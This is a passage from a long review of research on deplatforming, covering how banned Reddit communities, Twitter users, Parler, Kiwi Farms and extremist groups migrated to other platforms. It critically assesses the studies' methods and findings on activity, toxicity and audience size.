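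The paper concludes that communities do not respond uniformly to bans. That is true of their talk about migration, but activity rose in all three forums. On r/CringeAnarchy's counterpart, it had begun to rise before the ban. In the forum for r/fatpeoplehate, the share of messages about migration fell from 3.8% of 180 to 0.6% of 46,750, but the number rose from about seven to more than 250. The percentages depend on one person's reading of 609 sampled messages, since the automatic search for talk of migration proved unreliable. In the one case available, a quarantine had far less effect than a ban. After Reddit quarantined r/CringeAnarchy in September 2018, its Voat counterpart received 30 messages in three months.

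### What the arrivals did to Voat

*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* reports that the average toxicity score in six of Voat's general-interest forums doubled, from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 in mid-2018, and then levelled off. The scores came from a classifier trained to detect coded hatred as well as open insults. In Reddit's r/funny, the score stayed flat over the same years, while in Voat's version it ended up 1.8 times as high on average. The two sites' technology forums remained about equally civil.

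Newcomers rarely became central figures in these forums. In most months, fewer than 5% of them had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of established users. But they outnumbered the established users and mainly replied to one another, until their way of talking became the norm. After the QAnon ban of 2018, by contrast, the new arrivals gathered mostly in forums of their own, those who did visit the general forums mixed with the people already there, and toxicity stopped rising. A cohesive group may therefore be harder to break up than a loose one, but it may also disrupt other forums less because its members spread out less.

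The doubling in toxicity is an average over everyone active in a given month, so it does not show that Voat's older users became more toxic. The number of regularly active established users in the six forums fell from about 800 to 200 between 2015 and 2020, and if the milder ones left first, the average would have risen without anyone changing. "Newcomer" here means anyone who first posted after a given ban, whether or not they came from a banned community. Toxicity also rose gradually, without jumping at the dates of the bans, and it might have done so on any site that advertised a lack of moderation. The migrations probably contributed, because they supplied most of the newcomers in 2015, but the data can't show how much.

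The paper recommends that a site in Voat's position temporarily limit new accounts after a large ban elsewhere, because a large number of ordinary newcomers changes the site's habits more than a few ringleaders do. Voat did not want to do this because banned users were its main source of growth.

### Hostility that returns to Reddit

Members of a banned community can post on Reddit and on a fringe platform at the same time. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, examined which former members of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate did this. People who had been more toxic and more emotional on Reddit were more likely to post on the fringe site after the ban, which is a selection effect, and people with varied interests were less likely to. Contacts within the old community did not predict who would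 join the new site, but they helped predict who would stay active on both.

In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) asked what these people then did on Reddit. They found 1,016 former members of r/The_Donald who posted on both sites, 286 from r/Incels, and 176 from r/GenderCritical, a forum for feminists who hold that gender follows from biological sex. They paired each with a former member who had behaved similarly before the ban but apparently posted only on Reddit afterwards, and compared how the two groups changed over 18 weeks.

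People active on both Reddit and their community's new site became more toxic on Reddit than their counterparts. In the last of four four-week periods, the difference on a scale from 0 to 100 was 6.6 points for r/The_Donald, 10.3 for r/GenderCritical and 7.3 for r/Incels. Users from r/The_Donald and r/Incels also spent more of their time in Reddit forums resembling the banned one, but users from r/GenderCritical did not, perhaps because Reddit had closed the similar forums on the same day.

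Russo and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of taking part in the fringe site, but the timing only partly fits. They report that 84% of the people active on both sites first posted on the fringe site between the eighth and twelfth weeks after the ban, and only 10% did so earlier. Yet in the first four weeks the difference was already 7.7 points for r/GenderCritical and 8.3 for r/Incels. Unless these people were reading the fringe site long before they posted on it, something else had made them ruder. The obvious candidate is anger at the ban, which could also have led them to the fringe site later. The timing fits better for r/The_Donald, where the difference started at 2.3 points and nearly tripled.

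Even if the fringe sites caused the whole difference, it concerns few people. The 1,016 from r/The_Donald were less than 2% of the forum's regular members. A group that small could become much ruder without affecting the average tone of large forums, which may be why Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hateful words in the forums that took in members of communities banned in 2015. Some people who were active on both sites were missed because they had changed usernames, and Russo and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low. They suggest that Reddit could temporarily show posts by members of a banned community to fewer people. That would limit the damage from those who had joined a fringe site, but it would also penalize the much larger number who had not.

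### Communities that were ready to move

Most of these moves were possible because the communities had leaders and a working site to go to. The moderators of r/The_Donald had thedonald.win running months before they needed it, a core member of r/Incels opened a site as soon as the subreddit was banned, and Q told followers which forum to join. r/fatpeoplehate was less organized, but even its members could move to a site that looked and worked like Reddit.

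Researchers favoured such cases because these were observable. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two communities partly because leaders had backed the moves and the new sites were public. They note that a community scattered over private Telegram channels would have been much harder to study, for technical and ethical reasons. Monti and colleagues used r/fatpeoplehate because it was the only banned community with data on both Reddit and Voat that was unrelated to conspiracy theories. Cerulli and colleagues selected their 25 interventions from those that earlier studies had examined and for which they could still get data.

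Of the roughly 2,000 communities that Reddit closed in the Great Ban, these studies follow two, r/The_Donald and r/GenderCritical, to the sites where their members regrouped. This biases the picture in two directions. Most banned communities have no leader with a website ready, so their members probably move together less often than those of r/The_Donald did. But researchers can't distinguish people who continue in private groups from people who have quit, and those in private groups may include some of the most committed members.

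## Do the audiences of banned people follow them?

Banning one person, unlike closing a community, leaves the followers' accounts untouched. Most followers stay on the original platform, and those who try a new site usually keep using the old one. Banned people who open an account on a fringe platform, however, use it almost as intensively as regulars use Twitter.

### Banned people on Gettr

Gettr, a copy of Twitter that opened in July 2021, let researchers compare people banned from Twitter with similar people who weren't. Verified users could display their Twitter follower count on their Gettr profile, which linked the two accounts. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) collected nearly everything posted on Gettr up to May 2022. They found 1,588 verified users who were still active on Twitter ("dual users") and 454 whose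 accounts of the same name Twitter had suspended.

Gettr was the main platform for the banned users, 53% of whom were active there on an average day. The dual users, who still had Twitter, mainly used Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day, compared with 10% on Gettr.

The fivefold gap probably overstates the effect of a ban. The people Twitter banned may already have posted more than others, and Mekacher and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the tweets of suspended accounts. Their data also include only banned people who joined Gettr under their old username. Anyone who gave up social media after a ban, or went to Telegram instead, is missing, so the 53% is not the share of banned people who move to a fringe platform.

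The podcast host Joe Rogan's brief stay on Gettr in January 2022 created a rough natural experiment. Twitter had just suspended the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and Robert Malone, a critic of the Covid-19 vaccines. Rogan denounced Greene's suspension and opened a Gettr account on January 2, and a wave of new users arrived with him. He left on January 12 after criticizing the site's policies.

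To measure who stayed, Mekacher and colleagues used survival curves, a method common in medical research:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all days i up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of people still active on day i, and dᵢ is the number who stop for good on that day. If 10% of a group stop on the first day and 5% of the rest stop on the second, the curve is at 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so 85.5% remain.

Half of the unverified users who joined in July 2021 were idle after 216 days, compared with only 68 days for those who joined in January 2022. Rogan's departure also drove out many people who had been on Gettr since it opened, but the banned users who had joined in July left no faster than before. Everyone on Gettr experienced the same events at the same time, so a general decline of the site cannot explain why only some people left. Most likely, people left because they could return to Twitter, which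 banned users could not do. Another possible explanation is that the banned users, who had been more loyal to Gettr from the start, cared less about Rogan.

Of the dual users who were active on Twitter in July 2021, 98% were still active there in April 2022, and their activity did not dip in January 2022.

### Tone on Gettr and on Gab

Banned users did not become noticeably ruder the longer they spent on Gettr. Their posts there had a median toxicity score of 0.05, close to the 0.04 for users active on both Gettr and Twitter. Users of both platforms were ruder on Twitter, where their median was 0.09.

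Mekacher and colleagues think the reason is that Twitter had opponents to argue with. For every account that dual users mentioned on Twitter, they calculated

quote ratio = users who quote-tweeted the account / users who quote-tweeted or retweeted it

People usually retweet what they agree with, while a quote tweet adds a comment, often a hostile one. Among prominent accounts, the ratio of quote tweets to retweets was highest for the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi and lowest for the Republican Senate candidate Herschel Walker. Tweets that mentioned accounts with a high ratio were more toxic. Such quarrels were hardly possible on Gettr. People who used both platforms mentioned 132 Democratic politicians on Twitter, but the only Democrat known to have a Gettr account was Tulsi Gabbard, who later left the party.

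The ban itself could have made people harsher even though the trend on Gettr was flat. Without their old tweets, nobody can compare the banned users before and after, and the trend would also be flat if they had become harsher on arrival and stayed that way. Toxicity scores also do not measure claims of election fraud, which were more prominent on Gettr than in the dual users' tweets. Steve Bannon's podcast, which Twitter had banned, streamed regularly on Gettr and spread such claims about Brazil's 2022 election. Portuguese-language activity on the site rose in the weeks before rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. That timing does not show that Gettr contributed to the riot, but the posts were on a site that few outsiders watched.

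*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) reached a more worrying conclusion about Gab. The researchers took 29 million Gab posts from 2016 to 2018 and looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same usernames. They used a classifier to discard pairs that probably belonged to different people, which left 3,074 former Twitter users and 5,216 former Reddit users. Of the Twitter users whose dates the researchers could compare, 59% had opened their Gab account after their last Twitter post, as had 76% of the Reddit users after their last Reddit post. The others were on Gab before they lost their old account.

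The former Reddit users and the former Twitter users both posted more per day on Gab than they had before the ban. The former Reddit users also became more toxic. Among the former Twitter users, about 60% were slightly less toxic on Gab and 20% were much more toxic. Ali and colleagues got those percentages by comparing the distribution of toxicity scores on Twitter with the distribution on Gab. The comparison shows that the group became more divided, with a harsher extreme, but it does not track individuals.

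The increase in activity is less certain for Twitter users than for Reddit users. Twitter does not let researchers keep the tweets of suspended users, so Ali and colleagues relied on public archives, which held about a million tweets from 4,790 accounts, or roughly 200 each. The Twitter users in the study had posted more than 51,000 times each on average. If the archives missed most of what people wrote before the ban, they would seem more active afterward even if they were not. The Reddit histories were far more complete, and those users also became more active.

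The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Ali and colleagues compared people before and after a ban, while Mekacher and colleagues compared people's early and later posts on the new site. A jump in toxicity on arrival, followed by no further change, would fit both results. The samples also differed. Gettr's verified users had names and reputations to protect, and the site's unverified users scored much higher for toxicity, at 0.17. The Gab sample was not limited to verified users and may include people banned for spam or fraud, since neither Twitter nor Reddit published its reasons. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on which fringe platform people join. Testing this would require data on similar banned users on several sites, which no one has yet collected.

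### What Trump's audience did

The most detailed evidence on audiences comes from Twitter's ban of Donald Trump on January 8, 2021. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) used data from ComScore, which records the websites a panel of Americans visits on desktop computers. The study covered 12,400 panel members who visited Twitter at least once between January 1 and February 18. Almost none had lost their own accounts. Using data from McCabe and colleagues, Wei and Yang estimate that Twitter suspended about 0.23% of active link-sharing accounts that month.

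They counted daily page views on Twitter and on 28 alternative sites. Of these, 17 were social platforms such as Gab, BitChute and Telegram, and 11 were information sites such as Breitbart and The Epoch Times. They left out January 6 and 7, when the attack on the Capitol sent people online for news, and fitted an interrupted time series model to the remaining days.

Twitter use did not drop at the ban, but it went from growing by about 0.4% a day to declining very slightly. Visits to alternative sites jumped by about 6%. The published coefficients imply that these visits then fell by about 0.15% a day and would have returned to their starting level after about 39 days, just before the study ended. But visits had been growing before the ban, and measured against a continuation of that growth, the increase disappeared after about eight days. The eight-day figure is uncertain because the earlier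 trend comes from only five days at the start of January. The estimate for alternative sites also covers only 4,387 of the 12,400 panel members, presumably because the others never visited such a site in those seven weeks.

The average combines political groups that responded differently. Wei and Yang grouped people by the political slant of the news sites they had visited in the first five days of January, using published ratings. They compared the share of each group that visited a given site on an average day before and after the ban. The table adds up these changes for the alternative sites that gained or lost the most visitors, so someone who used both Gab and BitChute may count twice.

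| News sites visited before the ban | Pages read | Alternative social platforms | Alternative information sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or more | +8.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Right | 10 or more | +12.3 points | −12.3 points |
| Mildly right | 1 or more | +2.9 points | no comparable figure |
| Mildly right | 10 or more | +4.2 points | no comparable figure |

The 30 sites that gained most among readers of left-leaning news included no alternative social platforms. Frequent readers of left-leaning news used Twitter more immediately after the ban. Frequent readers of right-leaning news seemed to use it less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

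The most avid readers of right-leaning news used fringe social platforms more, but they visited fringe news sites such as The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit less, by about the same amount. Wei and Yang suggest that the removals on Twitter cut off links that had brought readers to these news sites. Interest in claims about a stolen election may also have been fading by then. Either way, some of what looks like migration to the fringe was a switch from fringe news sites to fringe social platforms.

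### Adding a site without leaving one

Wei and Yang also tested whether people gave up Twitter when they took up an alternative. They fitted the same model to each person separately and selected 2,926 people whose use of alternative sites jumped after the ban. These people's Twitter use did not fall at the same time. If anything, it rose slightly, and its later downward trend was close to zero. A second selection, of 1,823 people whose use of alternative sites kept growing after the ban, showed no decline in Twitter use at all. Giving up Twitter and taking up alternatives were separate processes, and the critics' argument depends only on people taking up alternatives.

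The researchers counted anyone with an estimated increase above zero as a new user, however small the increase, which weakens this test. If everyone's browsing had only varied at random, about half of the people would have qualified. The new users therefore probably include many people who had not adopted anything, which would hide a modest drop in Twitter use among those who had. But the result agrees with two others that do not share this weakness. Gettr's dual users stayed on Twitter throughout Rogan's visit, and most of the Reddit users who tried Voat in 2015 kept using Reddit.

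To separate the effects of the ban from those of the attack on the Capitol, Wei and Yang used YouTube as a comparison. The attack should have affected visits to both sites, but YouTube acted against Trump five days after Twitter did, and he had only 2.8 million followers there, compared with 88 million on Twitter. They mostly found no comparable effects on YouTube, which supports the view that the ban caused the changes. The exception was a slight downward turn in the trend on both sites, so the slow decline in Twitter use may have nothing to do with Trump.

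Some of the increase on Gab, BitChute and Rumble among readers of right-leaning news probably came from Parler users, since Parler went offline a few days after Trump's ban. The panel also excludes phones and tablets, so it misses much of people's social media use.

Given these limits, the study gives some support to the claim that banning a celebrity sends part of the audience to fringe sites. The people who went were already interested in right-wing politics, and most kept using Twitter. Seven weeks of web visits cannot show whether the new sites changed their views.

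### More posts, fewer readers

A banned person can post more often and still reach fewer people if their audience shrinks. The people whom Ali and colleagues tracked from Twitter to Gab had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. Suppose someone with those average followings posted twice a day on Twitter and ten times a day on Gab. The number of times their posts could appear in followers' feeds would fall from about 15,500 a day to 1,670, or by 89%. To match the Twitter figure, they would have to post more than 90 times a day on Gab.

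This comparison somewhat overstates the loss. The Twitter accounts often had years to collect followers, and many of the Gab accounts were new. A Gab follower may also read more closely than a Twitter follower who has forgotten about the account. But the accounts lost 98% of their followers, so the loss would probably still be large after correcting for these differences.

Likes and shares show a similar pattern for famous people. The New York Times compared Trump's posts from the four months before the bans with the statements he published by email and on his own websites until early May 2021. The median post drew 272,000 likes and shares and the median statement drew 36,000, according to Nieman Lab's *Deplatforming works, this new data on Trump tweets shows* (2021). Truth Social, his own platform, did not restore the audience. According to Axios' *Exclusive data* (2023), he averaged nearly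 96,000 likes per original tweet in the Novembers of 2016 to 2020, but fewer than 24,000 on Truth Social in November 2022 and fewer than 18,000 a year later. By then Twitter had lifted the ban, so he was partly choosing the smaller audience. Axios also noted that his poll numbers had risen while his engagement fell, so likes don't measure political support.

Counting likes on a few platforms doesn't show whether the audience has gone somewhere else. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* by measuring how often people searched for a banned person on Google or opened the person's Wikipedia article. A follower who now watches Alex Jones on an obscure website may still look him up in either place. The paper covers 165 bans of 101 influencers on Twitter, Facebook,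 Instagram and YouTube between 2016 and 2021.

Attention rose sharply in the month of a ban and then declined. To separate the effect of the ban from general trends, the researchers compared each banned influencer with influencers who were banned later. After 12 months, attention was 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than it would have been without the ban. The plausible ranges are wide, at 46% to 75% for Google and 24% to 57% for Wikipedia, but even the low ends are clear declines.

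Well-known influencers lost proportionally more attention than obscure ones. People banned for misinformation lost more than people banned for other reasons, although only 23 of the bans were for misinformation. In the journal version of the study, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet-i-Martinell (2025) also report that attention fell further when several platforms banned the same person.

The data are too limited to treat temporary and permanent bans as equally effective at reducing attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms consider temporary bans because these reduced attention about as much as permanent ones. But the Google estimate is compatible with a temporary ban leaving someone with anywhere from about half to more than twice as much attention as a permanent ban would.

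The researchers also argue that the true effect of a ban is at least as large as their estimate, because the scandals that precede bans draw attention that hides part of the decline. This is persuasive for the first weeks. But over a year, a scandal can end a career, because sponsors withdraw, broadcasters stop inviting the person and fans feel embarrassed. If this happened to some of the influencers, they would have faded without a ban, and the estimate would be too high. The comparison with people banned later does not remove this problem, because those people had not yet had their own scandals.

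Searches and encyclopedia visits also measure curiosity better than devotion, because committed fans already know where to find their favourite broadcaster. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between "deliberate" attention, when people seek an influencer out, and "coincidental" attention, when people come across him in their feed while looking for something else. They suspect that bans mainly reduce coincidental attention. Wei and Yang's results fit this idea, since the people who turned to fringe platforms were already the most immersed in right-wing news. A ban can therefore make it much harder for someone to recruit strangers while doing little to separate him from his core supporters.

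Those supporters may also be the ones who pay. Klinenberg, in *Does Deplatforming Work?*, linked the YouTube and BitChute accounts of 79 far-right video creators to their Bitcoin wallets and compared creators removed at different times. Some received a burst of donations after a ban, but he told The Forward in *How to fight far-right extremism?* that overall "they're losing revenue, they're losing viewers". One exception is Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist whom YouTube expelled in 2020. He set up his own video site, which now hosts dozens of other creators.

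### Visible without an account

A banned person's audience can still see their messages without following them elsewhere if other people repost the material. In the New York Times data, 11 of Trump's 89 statements after the bans drew at least as many likes and shares as his median post had before. Popular accounts still on the platforms had copied the statements and posted them. But Trump had to rely on others to choose which messages to spread, and most of his statements drew far fewer likes and shares than his posts had before the bans.

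Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny, depends much more on this kind of help. YouTube removed his official channels in August 2022. In *The Tate-space on YouTube*, Rieder, August and Latil (2026) examined the top search results for him in 2022 and 2024 and a collection of more than 112,000 videos. They found that he was still highly visible through interviews on other people's channels, remixes and fan-edited clips. YouTube removed a lot of this material, but its recommendations spread new videos faster than the company took them down. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Banned, But Not Gone* (2025) listed 100 popular videos from the previous year in which Tate promoted misogyny, with nearly 54 million views in total.

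The Center is a campaign group that deliberately looked for the most-viewed videos, and it has no comparable total from before the ban, so its figure does not show whether Tate's audience on YouTube grew or shrank. But banning Tate's account clearly did not keep videos of him off the platform. In contrast, the number of tweets about the three men whom Twitter banned between 2016 and 2018 collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that Tate's fans could re-upload his short videos, which a recommendation system then showed to people who had not asked for them.

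Influencers can also move their audiences to other platforms before any ban. *Alt‐health influencers and the threat of social media deplatforming* (2024) describes promoters of alternative medicine who use the constant threat of a ban to attract followers on mainstream platforms. They keep their content there mild enough to avoid removal and direct followers to fringe sites, where they post anti-vaccine and extremist material.

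## What happens when a whole site is taken offline, or when platforms act together?

The bans described so far left the fringe sites themselves online. After the attack on the Capitol, Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler on January 11, 2021, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. Parler's daily users, about 2.3 million people, all lost access at once, whether or not they had broken a rule, just as all of Voat's users had when that site closed.

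### Parler goes offline

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied the weeks up to February 25 using data from Nielsen, a market-research company that pays people to let software record what they visit. The data covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 phone users in the United States. Because the software records visits, the data include people who read without posting.

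Parler's daily share of phone users rose from a peak of 0.25% in October 2020 to 3.5% after the January 6 attack. When it went offline, use of ten other fringe platforms, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan, rose so much that total use of fringe sites was higher during the shutdown than before it. But the attack had also drawn attention to these sites, and some of the new visitors may never have used Parler.

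The researchers therefore compared two groups of panel members. People in one group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. People in the other had spent more than three minutes on other fringe platforms that month and less than three on Parler. After matching on demographic traits and earlier activity, 996 people remained, 344 of them Parler users. The model was

Yᵢₜ = γPₜ + λTᵢ + δPₜTᵢ + εᵢₜ

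where Yᵢₜ records whether person i visited a given kind of site on day t, Pₜ is 1 after the shutdown and 0 before it, and Tᵢ is 1 for Parler users. The effect of the shutdown is δ, the difference-in-differences estimate. The table gives it in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
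| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | no significant change | no significant change |
| Mainstream platforms | no significant change | no significant change |

After Parler went offline, its users used other fringe sites more, enough to offset their lost Parler use. The first two rows may not add up to the third, because someone who opened both Parler and Gab on the same day counts only once in the third.

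The result for all fringe platforms is more reliable than the two above it. The researchers chose each group by what its members had visited in December, and people chosen at a busy time tend to be less active later, even without a specific cause. This would lower the comparison group's use of other fringe sites and exaggerate the increase among Parler users. When all fringe sites are counted together, this drop affects both groups and largely cancels out.

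Twitter's ban of Trump and its mass removals are harder to separate from the shutdown, because they happened in the same days and Parler's users probably cared more about them than 4chan's did. Some Parler users may have turned to Gab or Telegram because of Twitter's actions. If so, the loss of Parler alone might have reduced their use of fringe sites. The study's sample of 344 Parler users is also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. It also counts a one-minute visit the same as a three-hour one.

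More than half of the people who had posted on Reddit's r/The_Donald did not post on its new site, whereas Parler's users kept visiting fringe platforms. Parler's users had several working alternatives, and reading another site takes less effort than posting there regularly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once, or acting before a period of unrest. Their data cannot show whether either would work, because the ten other platforms stayed open.

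### Parler returns under stricter rules

Parler had to tighten its rules on hate speech and hide objectionable posts from iPhone users before it could return to the app stores. In *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025) compared posts from the 11 months before the shutdown with 17.4 million posts from roughly the 11 months after the return. They used a random daily sample of English-language tweets as the comparison group. They averaged Perspective scores by day, counting any post that scored below 0.5 as zero.

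Before the shutdown, Parler scored higher than Twitter on every measure. Afterwards it came closer on all of them, but the size of the drop relative to the earlier gap varied between measures.

| Type of language | Parler's excess over Twitter before the shutdown | Fall after the return, relative to Twitter | Share of the excess that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.069 | 0.069 | all |
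| Toxicity | 0.106 | 0.081 | 77% |
| Insults | 0.148 | 0.082 | 55% |
| Severe toxicity | 0.117 | 0.057 | 49% |
| Threats | 0.161 | 0.041 | 26% |

Swearing fell to Twitter's level, but three-quarters of the excess in threats remained. For people worried about violence, this is less encouraging than the fall in the overall toxicity score.

Kumarswamy and colleagues' comparison with Twitter has weaknesses. They treat Twitter's moderation as constant, although Twitter carried out its mass removal in the same week that Parler went offline. If that made Twitter milder, they have underestimated Parler's improvement. They also attribute a late spike in the scores to Jack Smith's appointment as special counsel in November 2022, ten months after their data end.

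The larger problem is that only 432,654 of the 4 million accounts in the original sample posted publicly after the return. The rest had gone silent, deleted their accounts, changed their usernames or made their posts private. Kumarswamy and colleagues do not report removing these people's posts from the earlier averages. If they left those posts in, the departure of harsher users would account for part of the fall.

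The quality of links improved less than the language did. Links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites became less common, but links to sources that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check calls "questionable" became more common. Links to The Gateway Pundit rose from about 470,000 to 611,000, and links to Rumble rose from 165,000 to 744,000, although the later collection has less than a fifth as many posts. The ratings cover fewer than 3% of all links, so the raw counts for individual sites are more informative.

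Still, the app stores' condition for Parler's return probably changed behavior on Parler more than its disappearance changed behavior across fringe sites. A host or an app store can demand better rules in exchange for access, but only while the site might still come back. By the time Parler returned, though, its users had already found other sites, and those who disliked the new rules could stay there. Parler estimated in January 2022 that it had between 700,000 and a million active users, well below the number who had used it every day a year before.

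### Kiwi Farms and its owner

Several companies tried harder to close Kiwi Farms, the largest forum devoted to harassing individuals. Its targets include transgender and autistic people. In August 2022, armed police went to the home of a Canadian transgender activist after a forum member made a false report. She began a Twitter campaign urging the company Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from attacks designed to overload it.

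Cloudflare at first refused, arguing that a company handling so much of the internet's traffic should not judge content without a court order. On September 3 it changed its mind, saying that there was an immediate threat to human life and that the legal process was too slow to deal with it. Two replacement providers also withdrew within two weeks, and in October several large network operators blocked the forum's traffic. The forum was completely offline from September 19 to 26 and again from October 23 to 29.

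*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) uses more than 10 million of the forum's posts, going back to 2013. Daily posts, active users and visits fell by about half and had not recovered by the end of December 2022. Activity on the forum's main rival hardly changed, so a general decline of such forums cannot explain the drop. This also suggests that few members moved to the rival. Members talked in the forum's Telegram channels during the outages, at times posting more in total than before the campaign, and went back when the forum reopened.

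The campaign also drew attention to Kiwi Farms. Searches for it rose sevenfold and visits doubled after Cloudflare's decision, though only for a few days. Nearly 1,500 newcomers began posting. Their scores for toxicity and attacks on identity more than doubled in the first two weeks, then gradually fell to the level of existing members.

According to Vu and colleagues, 87% of casual members left, compared with half of the 5,159 core members, who had written 80% of the posts. Both figures overstate the effect because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, even people who had lost interest years earlier. This also exaggerates the difference between the groups, since someone who posted twice in 2015 was less likely than a heavy poster to still be active in 2022. The halving of daily activity is firmer evidence of the effect.

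Payment companies, an advertising network and hundreds of server providers had dropped Kiwi Farms in earlier years without reducing its overall activity. The 2022 campaign against the forum achieved more than any earlier effort, but the forum outlasted it. The owner had copies of all the content, maintained the software himself and founded his own hosting company. Tweets from the campaign peaked at nearly 900 on August 25 and had almost stopped a few weeks later. The activist who started the campaign declared the forum dead and moved on.

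Kiwi Farms regained its earlier level of activity at one point in 2023, then operated mainly on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach, from May to July. Vu and colleagues think halving a forum's activity may be the best result to expect from such a campaign. They have no data on offline harassment, so their study doesn't show whether the forum's victims were any safer.

They also doubt that governments would do better. A regulator that had to obtain a court order against one provider after another would take months to do what the companies did in days. Arresting the owner can end a site, as happened with the drug market Silk Road, but that would be harder with Kiwi Farms, whose owner had publicly denounced the crimes that some members committed. Under European human rights law, a state would also have to show that closing a whole community over those crimes was necessary and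 proportionate. The forum's recovery makes necessity harder to prove, because it suggests that closing the site doesn't work.

### How extremist groups choose platforms

Parler's users spread out across existing sites, and Kiwi Farms members waited for their site to return. Organized extremists plan their moves more carefully, according to the political scientist Tamar Mitts. Her book *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025) examines 114 militant and hate organizations across 67 platforms, with case studies of the Islamic State, the Proud Boys, QAnon and the Taliban.

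Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), in *Whack-a-Mole No More*, summarizes the argument that governments place the heaviest duties on the largest platforms, which leaves smaller ones with looser rules. Telegram, for example, has stayed below the size at which the European Union imposes its strictest requirements. An extremist group looks for the best combination of tolerance and audience, since the site with the loosest rules may have few people to reach. Featherman (2025), in *Why Propaganda, Hate and Political Extremism Thrive in the Attention Economy*, describes this as a trade-off between "authenticity", the freedom to post what the group really thinks, and "impact".

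Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group can choose among three sites. The largest would show each post to 1,000 people but removes 95 of every 100 posts, so an average post reaches 50 people. A medium-sized site would show each post to 200 people and removes 40 of every 100, so the average is 120. A tiny site removes nothing but has only ten readers. The group reaches the most people on the medium-sized site, which is neither the largest nor the most lenient. If that site adopted the largest site's rules, its average would fall to ten, and the group's best option would be the largest site, with an average of 50.

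Extremist groups can also use several sites at once. In *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem* (Wang, 2025), Mitts says they organize on small, permissive platforms and post milder material on Facebook, X or YouTube to reach strangers. The Taliban, for example, shifted its messages from violence toward government and civilian affairs, and QAnon adopted a hashtag from a real charity campaign against child trafficking.

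Mitts found that groups with very different beliefs adapt in similar ways, and she infers that the structure of the online world shapes their behavior. The groups could also be copying one another, but in either case their next moves would be easier to predict.

The Islamic State's move from Twitter to Telegram fits this account in part. Amarasingam (2021), in *The Deplatforming Debate*, reviews studies showing that replies, retweets and follower counts fell after Twitter began suspending the group's supporters in large numbers. The most dedicated supporters kept opening new accounts, but Twitter closed accounts faster than they could replace them, and less committed supporters drifted away. Telegram offered a large audience along with encryption and privacy. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that Mitts discusses encryption and privacy in the case study but leaves them out of her general conclusions,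 where she equates a platform's value with its audience size.

### When the next site refuses them

The Islamic State's next attempt to change platforms failed. In November 2019, Telegram and Europol, the EU's police agency, removed much of the group's network from the app. Supporters rushed to TamTam, a similar messaging service, which expelled them about 48 hours later. Most returned to Telegram, where it had become much harder to operate.

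Almost the same thing happened three years later to the Terrorgram Collective, a network of white supremacist channels that promoted terrorism. Winter's *The 'Great Migration'* describes how its administrators began moving to TamTam in November 2022, when Telegram became stricter after an attack on a gay bar in Bratislava. They called TamTam a copy of Telegram without the censorship. On December 5 TamTam removed the network, and even the strongest supporters of the move went back to Telegram. Some began exploring decentralized services, but these require members to trust whoever runs the server and work poorly for spreading propaganda.

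Winter concludes that sites can do more about migration than people often assume, provided they act as soon as a group arrives. He thinks moves last when a group has slowly built up a presence on the new site before moving, which matches what happened with r/The_Donald. Acting early also matters on the platform a group already uses. By the time Facebook began to remove Proud Boys pages in 2018, the group had some 50,000 followers, according to a figure from Mitts cited in Kirkus Reviews' review of her book, *Safe Havens for Hate*.

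The evidence for TamTam's success is fairly limited. Winter directs research at ExTrac, a company that monitors extremists, and his data count links to TamTam and mentions of it on extremist channels, not the number of people who moved. Some extremist networks also stayed on TamTam, on a smaller scale. But two attempts to move by unrelated movements failed within days or weeks, which suggests that banned groups do not always find a new platform.

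### What aligned rules achieve

TamTam acted alone, but Mitts also examined what happens when several platforms bring their rules closer together, which she calls convergence. Extremist organizations were then more likely to lose their official accounts. Olaizola Rosenblat and Featherman both report that the unofficial accounts supporters used to spread the same material were largely unaffected.

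One likely reason is that an official account has to identify itself, while a supporter's account may look like any other until it posts something forbidden. Losing official accounts may still matter a lot, because a group that communicates only through anonymous supporters has trouble proving that its instructions are genuine. QAnon followers moved to a new Voat forum in 2018 because they recognized that the messages telling them to go there came from Q.

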